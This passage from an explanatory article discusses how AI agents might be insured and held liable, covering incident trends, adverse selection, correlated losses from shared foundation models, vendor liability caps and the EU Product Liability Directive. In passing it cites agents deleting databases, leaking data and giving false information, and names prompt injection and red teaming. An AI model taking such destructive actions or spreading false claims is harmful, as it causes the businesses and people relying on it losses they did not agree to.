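AI incidents may be becoming less frequent relative to use but more costly. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), where Trout works, compared an index of public AI incidents with an index of use. Incidents roughly doubled each year from 2023 to 2025, but use grew much faster, so incidents per unit of use fell by about 80%. Trout and colleagues caution that the data is noisy and combines very different kinds of harm. They also think the largest losses are getting larger. They cite a lawsuit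 by Wolf River Electric, a solar company, which alleges that false claims in Google's AI search feature cost it tens of millions of dollars in contracts.

Trout and colleagues therefore want insurers to rely more on tests of the customer's current system. Performance evaluations, which simulate normal work, would help estimate how often the agent fails. Red teaming, in which testers try to make it fail, would help estimate how bad a failure could be. They recommend repeating the tests regularly, and some standards require them quarterly. Tests can account for differences in access that an industry average would hide, but a simulation can miss conditions in the customer's real systems, such as a forgotten token in a configuration file.

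### Careful customers may leave

Adverse selection happens when an insurance policy attracts mainly the customers who are most likely to claim. Suppose half of an insurer's potential customers have the broad access in the example and half have the narrow access, but the insurer can't tell them apart. The insurer would need to charge everyone the average of the two premiums, $61,111. That is more than six times the expected loss of a company with narrow access, so those companies would probably not buy the policy. The insurer would then have only customers with broad access and would have to charge them $111,111 each.

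This is the insurance version of Akerlof's market for lemons. The insurer has to verify what a company's agents can reach before it can offer a policy at $11,111 to companies whose agents have narrow access. Trout and colleagues suggest asking how much the agent does on its own, how the company configures its access, and whether staff can explain safeguards such as Meta's rule of two. They prefer audits to questionnaires because customers often give incorrect answers, sometimes on purpose.

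A company that passes an audit may still give its agent broader access the next day. Trout and colleagues expect insurers eventually to get usage records from model providers and cloud companies, as some car insurers already get records of how their customers drive. These records could include which tools the agent calls and how often it takes high-impact actions. Insured companies would have to share more information about their business, and that information would need to be protected.

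### When everyone claims at once

Insurance works best when customers suffer losses at different times, because the premiums of those who don't claim cover the losses of those who do. Losses from AI agents may not be spread out in this way. Trout and colleagues report that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google account for over 80% of the market for business access to foundation models, the general-purpose models on which developers build agents. A fault in one of these models could affect thousands of companies at once.

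Suppose an insurer has 1,000 customers, and each has a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. The expected total is $10 million. If the losses are independent, the total should exceed $20 million in fewer than one year in 500. If all the customers use the same model and a single fault would affect them all, the expected total is still $10 million, but there is a 99% chance of no loss and a 1% chance of a $1 billion loss.

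The insurer needs far more money in reserve in the second case. If holding money beyond the expected loss costs 5% a year, a reserve of $20 million adds $500,000 to the insurer's annual costs, while a reserve of $1 billion adds $49.5 million. Before profit, the cost per customer is $10,500 in the first case and $59,500 in the second. The accumulation loading would be 1.05 in the first case and 5.95 in the second, although every customer has the same expected loss.

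Real portfolios fall between these extremes. Customers use different models, and the same fault would do more damage at some companies than at others. Narrower access also reduces the worst-case loss. If it limited each customer's loss to $100,000, the worst case would fall from $1 billion to $100 million, even with all the customers still depending on one model.

Trout and colleagues consider this risk low or manageable today but expect that to change quickly. For now, they recommend that insurers exclude losses caused by failures of the underlying model. The exclusion protects insurers but leaves their customers with the risk, and it is difficult to apply. To find out whether the model or the customer's own configuration caused a loss, investigators might have to rerun the same prompts without the harness, which they could do only if the customer had kept detailed logs.

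### Who wrote the blueprint

The report by Trout and colleagues has 37 authors, including staff of the insurers QBE and Generali, the brokers Aon and Tysers, and AIUC, which maintains a standard for certifying AI agents. Others are academics or employees of Anthropic and OpenAI, and not all the authors endorse every claim. Insurers and brokers would gain from a larger market for AI insurance, and AIUC would gain if insurers required certification. The report discloses AIUC's interest in its standard and lists some of the standard's disadvantages.

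These interests matter most for the claim that insurance would make agents safer. The report supports this claim with a survey of German businesses, in which losses from cyber incidents rose by about 70% over four years among insured companies, compared with 250% across the economy. But insurers choose their customers, and companies that buy insurance may already be more careful. The report acknowledges that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurers improve security, and that insurance can encourage crime because it gives criminals reason to expect payment.

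### Who pays under the contract

The contract between an agent vendor and a business customer usually determines which of them pays for a failure. Software vendors commonly supply their products "as is", meaning they make no promise about how well the product will work. They also commonly cap their liability, often at an amount based on the customer's fees.

Two hypothetical vendors each charge $2,400 a year for a coding agent. The first caps its liability at one year's fees for any loss. The second has the same cap but raises it to ten years' fees if the agent leaks the customer's data. If the agent deletes a database and causes a $200,000 loss, the customer can recover at most $2,400 from either vendor, or 1.2% of the loss. If the agent instead leaks the data and causes the same loss, the second vendor may have to pay up to $24,000, which still leaves the customer with at least 88% of the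 loss.

A liability cap based on fees doesn't rise with the agent's access. Connecting the agent to a live database might increase the possible loss from $20,000 to $200,000, but the vendor would still owe at most $2,400 for a deletion. Above the cap, the vendor's only reasons to choose safer defaults are concern for its reputation and the risk of losing customers. But the vendor has good reason to insist on a cap, since it can't control which credentials its customers leave within the agent's reach. It couldn't take on an expected loss of $100,000 a year for a fee of $2,400.

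A cap on the vendor's liability can also raise the price of the customer's insurance. An insurer that pays a claim can usually take over the customer's right to recover money from the vendor, but it can't recover more than the customer could have. Some companies could therefore have an insurer that excludes failures of the underlying model and a vendor that pays almost nothing for them.

A company will find it harder to pass a loss on to its customers. Trout and colleagues cite a ruling that Air Canada had to honour a discount after its customer service chatbot invented a refund policy. The ruling supports holding a company responsible for what its software tells the public. However, the chatbot caused the loss by giving false information, not by using a credential or changing a live system. The case also didn't decide how an operator and its vendor should divide a loss.

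### The EU's revised Product Liability Directive

In the European Union, a contract can no longer protect software makers from some claims by individuals. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive on liability for defective products* (2024) replaces a 1985 law and applies to products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet. Free and open-source software is exempt if its developers supply it outside a commercial activity.

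The directive imposes strict liability. An injured person must prove that the product was defective, that they suffered damage, and that the defect caused it, but doesn't have to prove that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

Courts will have to decide whether overly broad default access is a defect under this definition, but the directive's introduction contains some guidance. A warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe. Makers must allow for foreseeable misuse, such as a machine operator's lapse of concentration. A court might apply similar reasoning to a person who approves a dangerous command after 50 harmless ones. A maker that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm that behaviour causes.

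The directive also makes defects easier to prove. Courts can order the maker to disclose evidence and must presume a defect if it refuses. If a case is so complex that proof would be excessively difficult, the injured person may need to show only that a defect was likely. They don't have to explain how the AI system works internally. The maker can challenge these presumptions, or avoid liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time. That defence would probably be hard to use for prompt injection, because researchers have publicly demonstrated such attacks many times.

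Only individuals can claim, and only for certain kinds of damage:

| Damage caused by a defective agent | Covered by the directive? |
|---|---|
| A person suffers an injury | Yes |
| Private family photos are lost, with no other copy | Yes |
| Private photos are lost but can be restored free of charge | Usually not, because there is no material loss |
| A laptop used for both work and private life is ruined | Yes |
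| Files used for both work and private life are lost | No |
| A company's database is lost | No |
| Personal data leaks, with no other damage | No, but data protection law may apply |
| A person loses money, with no injury or damage to property or data | No |

The directive would do little for most victims of the known agent failures. Even if its rules had applied, PocketOS couldn't have claimed for its database, nor Hugging Face for rebuilding its servers. A driver who arrived to find no record of their rental lost time and perhaps money, but suffered no injury and no damage to property or private data.

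Businesses must therefore rely on their contracts and on other national laws, which the directive leaves in place. The European Commission proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025 (Micallef Grimaud, 2026, *The EU's Approach To AI Liability*). A vendor can't use a contract to limit what it owes an individual under the product rules, but those rules don't stop it from capping what it owes a business. So the protection is weakest for business systems, where agents often have the most valuable access.

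Member states had until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Only Hungary had done so by June, according to Mondaq's *The Revised EU Product Liability Directive*. Matheson's *The New EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) reports that Ireland hadn't published even a draft by early December. In the United Kingdom, the Law Commission has proposed treating software and AI systems as products too. Its final report is expected in late 2027, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A “Product”* (2026), and the government would then decide whether to change the law.

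### Should liability be strict?

The usual alternative to strict liability is negligence, under which a company pays only if it failed to take reasonable care. One test of reasonable care is whether another precaution would have cost less than the harm it would have prevented. A negligence rule encourages companies to take worthwhile precautions, but gives them less reason to consider whether to use an agent for a job at all.

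In a hypothetical case, a vendor earns $30 from a job that would cause $100 of expected harm to outsiders. A sandbox costs $20 and reduces the expected harm to $40. Under negligence, the vendor buys the sandbox, owes nothing for the remaining harm and makes $10. But outsiders still bear the $40 of expected harm, so the job does $30 more harm than good. Under strict liability, the vendor would have to pay for that harm too, so it would turn the job down unless it could cheaply restrict the agent's access until the remaining harm was below $10.

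Victims rarely know what happened inside a company, such as which permissions an agent had or which alerts the staff ignored. Strict liability reduces this disadvantage because victims have to prove only a defect, not carelessness.

The main argument against making vendors strictly liable is that they often don't control the agent's access. In the example, suppose the vendor's customer could prevent the remaining $40 of harm by spending $5 on a narrower token. If the vendor pays for all the harm, the customer has no financial reason to spend the $5. The directive lets courts reduce compensation when the injured person was partly at fault, but not when a third party was. A vendor would therefore owe an injured outsider full compensation even if its customer's careless choice of token had contributed to the harm, though it might be able to recover some of that from the customer under national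 law.

Vendors may respond to liability by narrowing the default access for everyone. This could prevent many accidents, since users often keep the defaults, but it would also inconvenience people who need broad access and manage it carefully. Some vendors might raise prices or withdraw useful products. A small vendor might go bankrupt after a fault that affected thousands of people, and unless it had insurance, many of them would receive nothing.

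Liability can also discourage companies from learning from accidents. Trout and colleagues warn that companies may suppress the results of an investigation to avoid creating evidence of their negligence, as has happened with cyber insurance. Strict liability weakens this motive, because the victim doesn't need to prove negligence, but a company may still want to hide evidence of a defect. Trout and colleagues recommend requiring companies to disclose incidents and making the law clearer about who is liable.

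Strict liability is easiest to justify when an agent harms outsiders, who had no say in its access and no contract with anyone involved. The case for it is weaker between a vendor and a large business customer, because the customer chooses the credentials and can negotiate the contract. Holding operators responsible for the access they grant would also make sense. The directive does this in some cases, since its definition of a manufacturer includes anyone who develops a product for their own use. A company that builds its own agent and uses it commercially may therefore be strictly liable if a defect in the agent injures someone.
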